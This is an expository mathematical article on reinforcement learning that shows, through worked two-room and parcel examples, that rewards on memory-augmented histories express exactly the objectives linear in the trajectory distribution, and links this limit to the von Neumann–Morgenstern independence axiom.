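# Linearity in the trajectory distribution as the limit of what state augmentation can express

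## Trajectories, rewards and state augmentation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns to act so that its total reward is as high as possible on average. Designers use the reward to specify what they want, and researchers have long argued about how much they can express this way. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of such a signal, a claim now called the reward hypothesis.

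In the usual set-up, the reward depends only on the latest step, so it cannot express many ordinary goals. One example is "Leave by the door you came in through", because the right exit depends on which door was used earlier. The standard remedy is state augmentation, in which the designer adds a memory of past events to the state so that the reward can depend on that memory too. With enough memory, the reward can depend on the whole record of a run. Some goals still cannot be expressed this way, and the boundary between those that can and those that cannot has an exact mathematical form.

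### The basic terms

A very small *environment* might have two rooms, left and right, each with a red button and a blue button. An agent starts in the left room, pressing either button moves it to the other room, and the run ends after two presses. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The definition leaves out the reward so that one can hold the environment fixed and ask which goals a reward could express in it.

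A *policy* π gives the probability of each action. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state, such as "in the left room, press red with probability 0.7; in the right room, always press blue". A *history-dependent* policy may use the whole past, such as "in the right room, press the colour you did not press in the left".

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *history* is its initial part up to some time. Since the rooms always come in the same order here, the two colours identify a trajectory, and there are four of them: red–red, red–blue, blue–red and blue–blue. Policy and environment together fix the *trajectory distribution* P^π, which gives the probability of each trajectory τ:

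P^π(τ) = I(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × …

Here I is the starting distribution, T is the environment's rule for the next state, and hₜ is the history up to and including the state at time t. The stationary policy above gives red–blue probability 0.7 and blue–blue probability 0.3. A distribution is *realisable* if some policy produces it. The agent controls only the π factors, so in most environments some distributions are not realisable.

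A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest transition. For example, pressing red in the left room might give a reward of 1, pressing blue in the right room 2, and the other presses 0. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, red–blue has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and blue–blue a return of 1.8. The expected return of the policy is then 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 2.5. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lets the discount factor vary from transition to transition, so that one formula covers discounted, average and episodic rewards.

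The 2.5 can also be calculated from the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Its entries here are 0.7 for red in the left room, 0.3 for blue in the left room, and 0.9 for blue in the right room. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5. Under a Markov reward, the expected return is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of the occupancy measure. Researchers now also study objectives that don't have this form. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats standard reinforcement learning as the linear case of a wider problem, which includes imitating an expert by keeping the squared distance between two occupancy measures small.

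A *mixture* pP + (1−p)Q is the distribution of a trajectory drawn from P with probability p and from Q otherwise. If P always yields red–blue and Q always yields blue–red, their even mixture yields each half the time. No stationary policy can produce this mixture. An agent that tosses a fair coin in each room gets all four trajectories, including red–red and blue–blue, with probability ¼ each, because the tosses are independent. A history-dependent policy can produce the mixture by tossing a fair coin in the left room and choosing the other colour in the right. Mixing trajectory distributions is therefore different from averaging two policies room by room.

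An *objective* is any rule J that scores or ranks policies. Expected return is one example. Only the ranking matters because, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a value of 4.3 has meaning only through the preference it represents. A reward *recovers* an objective when it ranks all policies as the objective does.

### A goal that needs memory

The two rooms are a short version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They describe a task by a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward makes those policies better than all the others. In their two-state example, the acceptable policies take a different action in each state, so in the rooms red–blue and blue–red are acceptable, while red–red and blue–blue are not.

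No Markov reward can produce that ranking. Putting red–blue above red–red requires a higher reward for blue than for red in the right room, while putting blue–red above blue–blue requires the opposite. A Markov reward cannot meet both requirements because it cannot depend on the earlier press. Subramani and colleagues derive this contradiction for a version that runs forever from a random starting state, and Abel and colleagues find that no other discount factor or transition rule removes it.

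The team's short summary (2021) gives a more familiar case, a robot that should go all the way round a block, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why a Markov reward cannot express a similar task, "always go in the same direction". Under a Markov reward, each state has its own set of best actions, and any policy that picks from those sets is optimal, however it combines them. If both directions are optimal, then switching back and forth between them is optimal too.

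Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether a Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets failed. The share that passed fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The room example suggests why: when the good policies differ more, a reward that accepts all of them also accepts more unwanted combinations of them. The check runs in polynomial time and returns a suitable reward whenever one exists.

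If the state also includes the colour of the first press, the right room splits into two augmented states, "right, after red" and "right, after blue". The reward can then be 1 for a press in the right room that differs from the remembered colour, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, red–blue and blue–red each have a return of 0.9, and red–red and blue–blue have a return of 0, which is the ranking the task requires. The reward is Markov again if the memory counts as part of the state.

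Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of repair to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). For the version that never ends, Subramani and colleagues use a reward machine, which moves between a few internal states as events occur and gives reward according to its current state. Theirs has three states: nothing pressed yet, last press A, and last press B. Both good policies get a return of γ/(1−γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9, and both bad ones get 0.

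The same construction works for much longer tasks. *LANTERN* (2026) describes the general method, which is to write the task as a finite automaton (a list of memory states with a rule for updating them) and pair each state of the environment with each state of the automaton. An ordinary learning algorithm then works on the paired states without change. The memory can also be a number. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) store the rewards the agent has collected so far, so that its next action can depend on the running total.

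With two actions per step, there are more than a million possible action sequences after 20 steps, and a reward that may depend on the sequence in any way is infeasible to learn by trial. Abel and colleagues limited their study to Markov rewards partly because of this growth. The room task avoids this problem because the agent needs to remember only one colour. The limit on what memory can express is separate from the difficulty of learning, and it holds even for an agent with perfect recall and unlimited time.

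Augmentation gives memory to both the reward and the policy, but a task may need only one. Both good policies in the room task are stationary, so only the reward needs memory. If the agent tosses a coin in the left room, the policy needs memory too. One such agent repeats its first colour and another switches, but both press each button in each room half the time. Their occupancy measures are therefore identical, and every Markov reward gives them the same expected return, although one always fails the task and the other always succeeds. The reward with memory gives 0 to the agent that fails and 0.9 to the one that succeeds.

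### One parcel, two people

In all of these cases the record of the run contained the missing information, but in the following, much simpler problem it does not. A robot has one parcel, which it gives to Ann with probability q and otherwise to Bob, and then the run ends. There are two trajectories, "Ann" and "Bob", and a policy amounts to a choice of q. Here are four goals that someone might have for the robot.

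| Goal | What it depends on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance in what Ann receives | q(1−q), the variance of the number of parcels she gets | q = 0 or q = 1 |
| Unpredictable delivery | the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how hard it is to guess | q = ½ |
| Equal chances | the distance of q from ½ | q = ½ |
| Good behaviour behind a door the robot never reaches | what the policy prescribes in a room where no run ever goes | any q, with the right rule for that room |

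Suppose that Ann gets the parcel. The complete record of the run is then "the robot gave the parcel to Ann", whether q was 0.5 or 0.99. But at q = 0.5 the two people had equal chances and the variance is 0.25, while at q = 0.99 Bob had almost no chance and the variance is about 0.01. A reward that depends only on the record, however detailed, must be the same in both cases. State augmentation has no forgotten first press to restore here, because the robot makes its only choice at the very start.

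Skalse and Abate give an example similar to the equal-chances goal. They show that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the *only* optimal policy. If the even mix is optimal, each of the three moves is optimal too, so a player who always plays rock does just as well. The same is true of the parcel. A reward can make the robot indifferent between Ann and Bob, but then every value of q is optimal, including q = ½.

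Suppose the robot never enters a certain closed room, and two policies agree on q but differ in what they would do inside. Every trajectory has the same probability under both policies, so no expected return of any kind can distinguish them. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever visits. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of rewards. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal concerns what happens, which makes the two policies equivalent by definition. Subramani and colleagues count preferences between such policies among possible objectives, and show that a function defined directly on policies can express them. The difference between the policies matters to someone who wants to know how the robot would behave if the door were open.

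These examples illustrate the thesis that adding memory to the state lets a reward express goals that depend on the past of a run, but not goals that depend on how probability is spread over runs.

"Spread" needs a definition, because expected return also depends on the probabilities of trajectories, though only as weights in an average. An objective is *linear* if it has the form J(π) = Σ P^π(τ) f(τ), where f scores each trajectory without regard to how likely it was. Memory allows f to be arbitrarily complex, but the objective is still an average. Variance, entropy and equality of chances use the probabilities in other ways, and the behaviour behind the door does not appear in the probabilities at all. The claim that rewards with memory express exactly the linear objectives needs a proof, which is closely connected to independence, an old axiom about choice under risk.

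Kim and colleagues give a small example in which the best policy depends on whether scoring or averaging comes first. An agent collects two separate totals, and the score is the sum of their logarithms, which favours balance between them. If the designer scores each run and then averages the scores, the best policy always takes one balanced action and scores log 16, and the state only needs to include a running total. If the designer instead averages the totals over runs and then scores the averages, the best policy tosses a fair coin between two other actions and scores log 25, although either action alone would score only log 9. A reward on augmented states can express the first objective because the logarithm applies to single runs. In the second problem, the logarithm applies to the whole distribution, so the researchers have to optimise over that distribution directly.

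## Why rewards on augmented histories express exactly the linear objectives

A reward with memory needs a rule for updating the memory and a rule for paying the agent. The memory starts at a fixed value m₀. After each step, an update rule U computes the next value from the current one and the latest transition, and the reward depends on the same inputs:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

rₜ = r(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

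*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives this definition for reward machines, whose memory has only finitely many values. In its example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and the memory's three values are no visit yet, one visit, and more than one. At the other extreme, m can be the whole history, with U appending the latest transition.

### From a reward to a linear objective

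Take any trajectory τ. Its states and actions are given and m₀ is fixed, so U determines m₁, then m₂, and so on to the end. The memories and transitions determine the rewards, and the rewards determine the return:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The policy affects how often τ occurs, but it has no effect on what τ pays. The expected return is therefore

J(π) = Σ P^π(τ) G(τ),

which is a linear objective with f = G. Subramani and colleagues prove this for reward machines, but the size of the memory plays no part in the argument, so it also holds when m is the entire history.

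*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies environments in which both the next observation and the reward can depend on the entire history. This dependence changes which trajectory distributions are realisable, but the expected return is still a weighted average of fixed scores.

Random rewards do not make any nonlinear objectives expressible either. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that a standard reward machine gives exact rewards, such as 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum in a mining task, and extends the machines to noisy rewards. If the noise depends only on the memory and the transition, f(τ) is the return along τ averaged over the noise.

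Linearity gives a quick test. If J(P) is the value of a policy with trajectory distribution P, then

J(pP + (1−p)Q) = pJ(P) + (1−p)J(Q).

The expected return of a mixture of trajectory distributions is the weighted average of the expected returns of its components. An objective that gives some mixture a different value therefore cannot be the expected return of any reward, even one that depends on the full history.

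### From a linear objective to a reward

For the converse, suppose that a designer has a score f for every trajectory and that every run lasts T steps. The simplest way to turn f into a Markov reward is to store the whole history in the state, give zero reward until the last step, and then give f(τ). *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) does this by unrolling the environment into a tree in which each node is a history, and attaching each trajectory's reward to its leaf. Only one path leads to each leaf, so the reward at a leaf can depend on the whole trajectory and still be Markov.

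Bowling and colleagues spread the payment over the run. They take a utility u for every history, including unfinished ones, and pay the change in utility that each transition brings. If h·t is the history h extended by the transition t, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

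[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(h_T) − u(h_{T−1})] = u(h_T) − u(h₀)

If u equals f on complete trajectories and 0 at the start, the total reward is f(τ). Even if u(h₀) varies with the starting state, the ranking of policies stays the same, because no policy can influence where a run starts. Bowling and colleagues derive u from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. A designer who already has f can choose u freely on unfinished histories, and setting it to 0 there recovers the single reward at the end.

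The environment with two rooms and two buttons gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the scores are 10 for red–blue, 9 for blue–red, 2 for blue–blue and 0 for red–red. No Markov reward can produce these scores, as in the original room task. Let u be 0 at the start, 2 after a first press of red, and 4 after a first press of blue.

| Trajectory | Score f | First reward | Second reward | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 |
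|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–blue | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| blue–red | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| blue–blue | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| red–red | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The plain sums match the scores, so an agent that tosses a fair coin in each room also has the right expected total. Its average first reward is 3 and its average second reward is 2.25, which add up to 5.25, the average of the four scores.

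However, the last column now wrongly ranks blue–red above red–blue. Discounting shrinks the second reward, so the intermediate utilities no longer cancel. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same problem when an agent earns a reward for each stepwise improvement, and recommends a single reward at the end as the simplest alternative.

The designer can keep the stepwise rewards by dividing the reward at time t by γᵗ, since t can be read from the stored history. In the rooms, this doubles the second rewards to 16, 10, −4 and −4, and the discounted sums become the correct 10, 9, 2 and 0. When a designer supplies the reward, Bowling and colleagues avoid the issue by having the designer apply any discount beforehand, so the agent only adds up the rewards it receives.

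Storing whole histories makes the number of augmented states grow exponentially with the history length H. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts this number on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H. Bowling and colleagues accept that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history.

Many scores need far less memory:

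- To combine several objectives that discount the future at different rates, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* adds only one number per objective to the state.
- For tasks that a run either fulfils or fails, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* limits the growth to at most linear in the number of states and in the length of the run.
- If f depends only on the total reward collected, the running total is enough. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the policy loses nothing either. For any history-dependent policy, some policy that sees only the state and the running total produces the same probabilities for both at every step.

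For runs of fixed length, then, an objective is the expected return of some reward with memory if and only if it is linear in the trajectory distribution. If only the ranking of policies matters, the objective can also be any rescaling of a linear one that preserves the ranking.

### The parcel again

The robot that gives its parcel to Ann with probability q, and otherwise to Bob, has only two trajectories. Whatever the memory contains, the reward comes to some total a when Ann gets the parcel and some total b when Bob does. The expected return is

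J(q) = qa + (1−q)b = b + (a−b)q.

This is a straight line in q, so only three rankings are possible. If a is larger than b, the line rises and q = 1 is best. If b is larger, the line falls and q = 0 is best. If the two are equal, every q is equally good. The table compares the line for a = 3 and b = 1 with three other quantities.

| Quantity | q = 0 | q = ¼ | q = ½ | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
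| Expected return, 1 + 2q | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance, q(1−q) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy in bits | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two chances, min(q, 1−q) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last three quantities fail the mixture test. Each is 0 for both "always Ann" and "always Bob", so a linear objective would also be 0 at q = ½, the even mixture of the two, but each of these quantities is positive there. Plotted against q, the variance and the entropy are smooth curves, and the smaller chance is two straight lines that meet at a peak.

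Rescaling doesn't help, because a straight line with the same value at q = 0 and q = 1 has that value everywhere in between. So no reward can make ½ strictly better than both ends, as someone who wants unpredictable delivery or equal chances would like, or strictly worse than both, as someone who wants low variance would like.

### Nonlinear functions inside the expectation

An objective remains linear in P^π even if a designer applies a nonlinear function g to the return before averaging, such as a logarithm that makes large totals count for less. The objective is J(π) = E[g(G(τ))], where G is the return under an ordinary Markov reward. It is linear in P^π because each trajectory has one fixed score, g(G(τ)). Subramani and colleagues call this formalism inner nonlinear Markov rewards.

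They also prove the converse (their Theorem 3.1). Inner nonlinear rewards can express every ranking that arbitrary functions of trajectories can, even though the underlying reward is memoryless. Allowing g to combine several returns does not expand the set of rankings they can express.

The proof turns the return into a code for the trajectory. Suppose an environment has n possible transitions. Number them from 0 to n−1, and let each transition pay its own number. Now compare two trajectories that first differ at some step. Relative to the discount at that step, the difference there is at least 1, while all later differences together come to at most

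(n−1)(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = (n−1)γ/(1−γ).

This is less than 1 whenever γ < 1/n. Later steps then cannot cancel the first difference, so no two trajectories have the same return. Each return therefore identifies its trajectory, and g can assign that trajectory whatever score the designer wants.

In the two rooms, the rewards can be 0 for pressing red in the left room, 1 for blue in the left room, 2 for red in the right room and 3 for blue in the right room. With γ = 0.1, the digits of the return record both presses, so the state doesn't have to store the first one. The return is 0.3 for red–blue, 0.2 for red–red, 1.2 for blue–red and 1.3 for blue–blue. Setting g(0.3) = 10, g(1.2) = 9, g(1.3) = 2 and g(0.2) = 0 recovers the scores from the earlier table.

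This method is impractical. An environment with 100 states and ten actions can have 100,000 transitions, so γ would have to be below 0.00001. Five steps into the run, a reward would be multiplied by less than 10⁻²⁰, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this precision problem and note that their g need not be continuous or increasing. In the two-room example, g drops from 10 to 0 when the return changes from 0.3 to 0.2, so a learner could infer little about one return from nearby returns. They suggest repeating the comparison with limits on g and on numerical precision, and expect that functions of trajectories would then be strictly more expressive in many practical situations.

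A function applied *after* averaging behaves differently, as in the example of Kim and colleagues. Subramani and colleagues give one that equals 1 if the expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If giving the parcel to Ann earns a reward of 1, all policies that give her at least a one-half chance of getting it rank equally, above the rest, and no linear function of q produces this ranking.

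### Runs that never end

The converse above relied on the rewards adding up to f(τ) by the last step, but an endless run has no last step. There are also infinitely many trajectories, and each may have probability zero, so the sum Σ P^π(τ) f(τ) becomes an expectation, E[f(τ)]. This objective is still linear, but a discounted reward may not be able to express it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating conditions on infinite trajectories, such as "always avoid the stairs" or "eventually reach the door". A formula is either true or false of a given trajectory. The probability of satisfying it is therefore the expectation of a function f that is 1 on trajectories where the formula is true and 0 on the others, so the objective is linear in the trajectory distribution.

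Limit-average reward scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Subramani and colleagues show that it is linear by moving the limit inside the expectation, which requires the running average to converge on almost every trajectory. It does so when a stationary policy acts in a finite environment, but a history-dependent policy can prevent it from converging. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* allows for such policies by using the limit inferior of the expected averages, which is roughly the lowest level they keep returning to.

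This version can break linearity. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0 at every step. Policy A takes 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, and policy B always does the opposite. Both running averages oscillate forever between about ⅓ and ⅔, so both policies are worth ⅓. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows A or B has an expected reward of ½ at every step, so this mixture is worth ½, whereas a linear objective would give it ⅓.

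Even where these objectives are linear, discounted reward machines cannot express all of their rankings. Subramani and colleagues prove this (their Proposition 3.5) with an environment in which the agent can stay in its starting state or leave it for good. The policy π_α leaves with probability α at each step, and the goal is never to leave. The agent is certain to succeed if α is 0, but with any α above 0 it is certain to leave eventually, so its probability of success is 0. The goal ranks α = 0 first and ties all the other policies, including α = 0.001 and α = 0.1. A limit-average reward of 1 for each step in the starting state produces the same ranking.

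If a discounted reward with γ = 0.9 gives 1 for each step that begins in the starting state, the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9(1−α)). This is 10 for α = 0, about 9.9 for α = 0.001, and about 5.3 for α = 0.1, but the last two should be equal. No other bounded reward with a fixed discount works either, because nearly all of the return comes from a limited number of early steps. As α approaches 0, the agent almost always stays in the starting state during those steps, so its expected return approaches that of an agent that never leaves. If all policies with α above 0 have the same expected return, the policy with α = 0 must therefore have it too.

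The proof relies on a finite reward machine having bounded rewards. With unbounded rewards and a memory of the time, the designer can impose a penalty of 1/γᵗ for leaving at time t. The discounted penalty is then 1 no matter when the agent leaves, so the expected return is 0 for α = 0 and −1 for every other α, which gives the correct ranking.

Replacing the discounted sum with a limit average also avoids the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that finite memory is then enough for every LTL condition, and for the wider class of ω-regular conditions, so that the best policies for the reward also maximise the probability of meeting the condition. The memory is necessary because, without it, a single visit to the petrol station does not affect the long-run average, and a car that never goes there does as well as one that goes once.

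"Press red infinitely often" is harder still, because no convergent sum of history rewards can reproduce it, even with unlimited memory and unbounded rewards. This follows from the definitions. Let u(h) be the sum of all rewards, after any discounting, up to the end of history h. Suppose, for contradiction, that on every endless run u converges to 1 if the run has infinitely many red presses and to 0 if it has finitely many.

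1. Press red until u rises above ⅔. This has to happen at some point, because pressing red for ever would take u to 1.
2. Press blue until u falls below ⅓. This has to happen too, because pressing blue for ever from here would leave only finitely many reds and take u to 0.
3. Go back to the first step, and repeat for ever.

The resulting run contains infinitely many reds, so u should converge to 1, but it keeps falling below ⅓, so no such u exists. The same argument works for any two values in place of 1 and 0, so a reward cannot even reproduce the ranking. By contrast, the designer can easily express "press red at least once" by giving a reward of 1 for the first red press and nothing afterwards, with the correction for discounting if necessary.

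This result fits the classification in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies how the value of an endless run can depend on the values of its finite beginnings. "Infinitely often" conditions are of the limit-superior type, in which a run's value is the highest level to which the values of its beginnings keep returning. Here, a beginning can count 1 if it ends in red and 0 otherwise. A discounted sum whose weights come from a finite set is much more restricted, because two runs that share a long enough beginning must have nearly the same value.

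The derivation relies on history-dependent policies, which can produce the run that switches for ever. Suppose instead that there is only one room and the agent must press red with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above 0, the agent is certain to press red infinitely many times, and otherwise it never does. The goal then gives the same ranking as "press red at least once", which a history reward can express.

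To handle endless runs without requiring the sums to converge, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some time on, its expected total reward is never lower. With a reward of 1 for each red press, a fixed sequence with infinitely many reds eventually overtakes any fixed sequence with finitely many. But the rule also ranks red at every step above red at every second step, although both sequences contain infinitely many reds and are equally good under the original goal.

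## The independence axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for trajectories

The match between rewards with memory and linear objectives assumes a score f. Most people who set a goal have no such score and know only that they prefer one kind of behaviour to another. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences between risky options come from averaging a score. Applied to trajectories, their theorem identifies the goals that a reward on augmented histories can express. Independence is the axiom that matters most for the limits of memory.

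### The four axioms

Assume for now that there are finitely many trajectories and that someone can compare all distributions over them. Write P ≿ Q if P is at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q if P is strictly better, and P ∼ Q if they are equally good. A trajectory τ also counts as a distribution, the one that yields τ for certain. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, the axioms are:

- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P, or both.
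- Transitivity: if P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R.
- Continuity: if P ≿ Q ≿ R, then for some p from 0 to 1 the mixture pP + (1−p)R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: for any P, Q and R and any p strictly between 0 and 1, P ≿ Q if and only if pP + (1−p)R ≿ pQ + (1−p)R.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a score f such that

P ≿ Q exactly when Σ P(τ) f(τ) ≥ Σ Q(τ) f(τ).

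The score is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

Completeness allows indifference but not a refusal to compare, so someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates it. An objective that gives every policy a number automatically satisfies completeness and transitivity. Subramani and colleagues therefore conclude that a ranking of trajectory distributions must violate continuity or independence if no score of trajectories can produce it.

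Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain independence with a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. If it landed heads, both options give R. If it landed tails, one gives P and the other gives Q. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so anyone who prefers P to Q should also prefer the mixture that contains P. Not everyone accepts this reasoning for every goal.

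### How the proof works

The proof compares every trajectory with the best and worst ones. The environment with two rooms and two buttons has four trajectories. We can imagine someone who ranks them, from best to worst, as red–blue, blue–red, blue–blue, red–red.

1. Calibrate. By continuity, some gamble between the best and the worst trajectory is exactly as good as blue–red. If that gamble gives red–blue with probability 0.9 and red–red otherwise, then f(blue–red) = 0.9. If the matching probability for blue–blue is 0.2, then f(blue–blue) = 0.2. The best trajectory scores 1 and the worst 0.
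2. Substitute. An agent that tosses a fair coin in each room produces each trajectory with probability ¼. Independence allows us to replace any part of a mixture with something equally good. The ¼ chance of blue–red becomes a 0.225 chance of red–blue and a 0.025 chance of red–red. The ¼ chance of blue–blue becomes 0.05 and 0.2. The result is a gamble with a 0.525 chance of red–blue and a 0.475 chance of red–red.
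3. Compare. Every distribution reduces to such a gamble, and the gamble with the larger chance of the best trajectory is better.

The probability of the best trajectory in the final gamble is Σ P(τ) f(τ), which is the average score. The scores here are a tenth of those used earlier for the same trajectories, so 0.525 corresponds to the earlier 5.25.

The last step sounds obvious, but it also relies on independence. Let v and w be two chances of the best trajectory τ⁺, with v larger than w, and let τ⁻ be the worst. The gamble with chance v is the mixture

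wτ⁺ + (1−w)M, where M gives τ⁺ with probability (v−w)/(1−w) and τ⁻ otherwise.

The gamble with chance w is the same mixture with τ⁻ in place of M. Since M is better than τ⁻, the first gamble is better by independence.

For the other direction of the theorem, suppose a score already exists. Mixing P and Q with the same R adds (1−p) times the average score of R to both sides of the comparison. This term cancels, so independence holds.

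The other three axioms do not require averaging. Suppose the parcel robot's owner wants Ann and Bob to have equal chances, and so ranks policies by min(q, 1−q), where q is again Ann's chance. This ranking is complete and transitive because it comes from a number, and continuous because that number changes gradually with q. Calibration also works, since "always Ann" and "always Bob" get the same score. The proof fails at substitution. If we replace Ann with the equally good Bob in a fair coin toss between them, equal chances become certainty for Bob, which the owner likes less. For an owner who wants low variance, the same step fails in the opposite direction, because the replacement removes the variance and improves the option.

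### The axiom that memory replaces

The four axioms guarantee a score for each trajectory, but the matching reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues ask what else must hold for a Markov reward to be enough, if the discount factor may vary from transition to transition. Their answer is a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the distribution that results from putting the transition t in front of every history drawn from A. The axiom says that each transition t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

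1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

The weights are there to express a comparison of differences as a comparison of gambles. If u is the utility that the first four axioms provide, taking expectations on both sides and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Going through t first may shrink the gap between A and B by a fixed factor, but it cannot change the gap's sign. If γ(t) = 1, someone who faces two equally likely histories is indifferent to which one t precedes.

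The Markov reward follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

and applying it again and again produces a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that every such reward satisfies the five axioms. They have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

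The fifth axiom also makes preferences much easier to collect. The algorithm calibrates each transition t once alone and once as two in a row, then computes the discount as γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. The number of steps grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of transitions. With only the first four axioms, a designer might have to calibrate every history separately.

The room task violates the fifth axiom, because the better colour in the right room depends on the first press, and no choice of γ(t) allows that. Memory resolves the conflict by making the same press a different transition after red than after blue. Bowling and colleagues suggest a variant of the axiom for states that include a finite memory. This variant would need to hold only for sequences that the memory can produce. If the memory holds the entire history, each augmented transition has only one possible past, so the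 reward u(h·t) − u(h) always exists and the fifth axiom is no longer needed.

State augmentation cannot do the same for independence, which treats each trajectory as a single outcome and concerns only how probability is spread over those outcomes. Storing the history lengthens each trajectory's description but changes neither the number of trajectories nor the probabilities each policy gives them. The owner who prefers a coin toss to both "always Ann" and "always Bob" still has that preference, which violates independence.

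Earlier work derived Markov rewards in similar ways. Silviu Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, added conditions to the four axioms and argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture all rational preferences. Pitis worked with preferences over state-policy pairs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use finite trajectories and add a single axiom, memorylessness, under which A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows, which may be larger than 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the rewards add up. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom once γ(t) may exceed 1. All of these results keep the original four axioms, so none covers a goal that violates independence.

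### A constraint on the average

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Designers often face such problems when they have a budget or a safety requirement. Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which the agent chooses L or R twice and accumulates two separate rewards.

| Trajectory | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
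|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximize expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at least 0. Any distribution that meets this constraint ranks above any that doesn't. The next table compares two options before and after mixing each evenly with RR.

| Distribution | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = ½RL + ½RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
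| B = LL | 1 | −1 | no |
| ½A + ½RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| ½B + ½RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is preferred to B because B violates the constraint. When each is mixed with RR, both mixtures satisfy the constraint and the one containing B has the larger r₁, so the preference reverses and independence fails. RR's surplus of r₂ makes up for B's shortfall, but A already meets the constraint without it.

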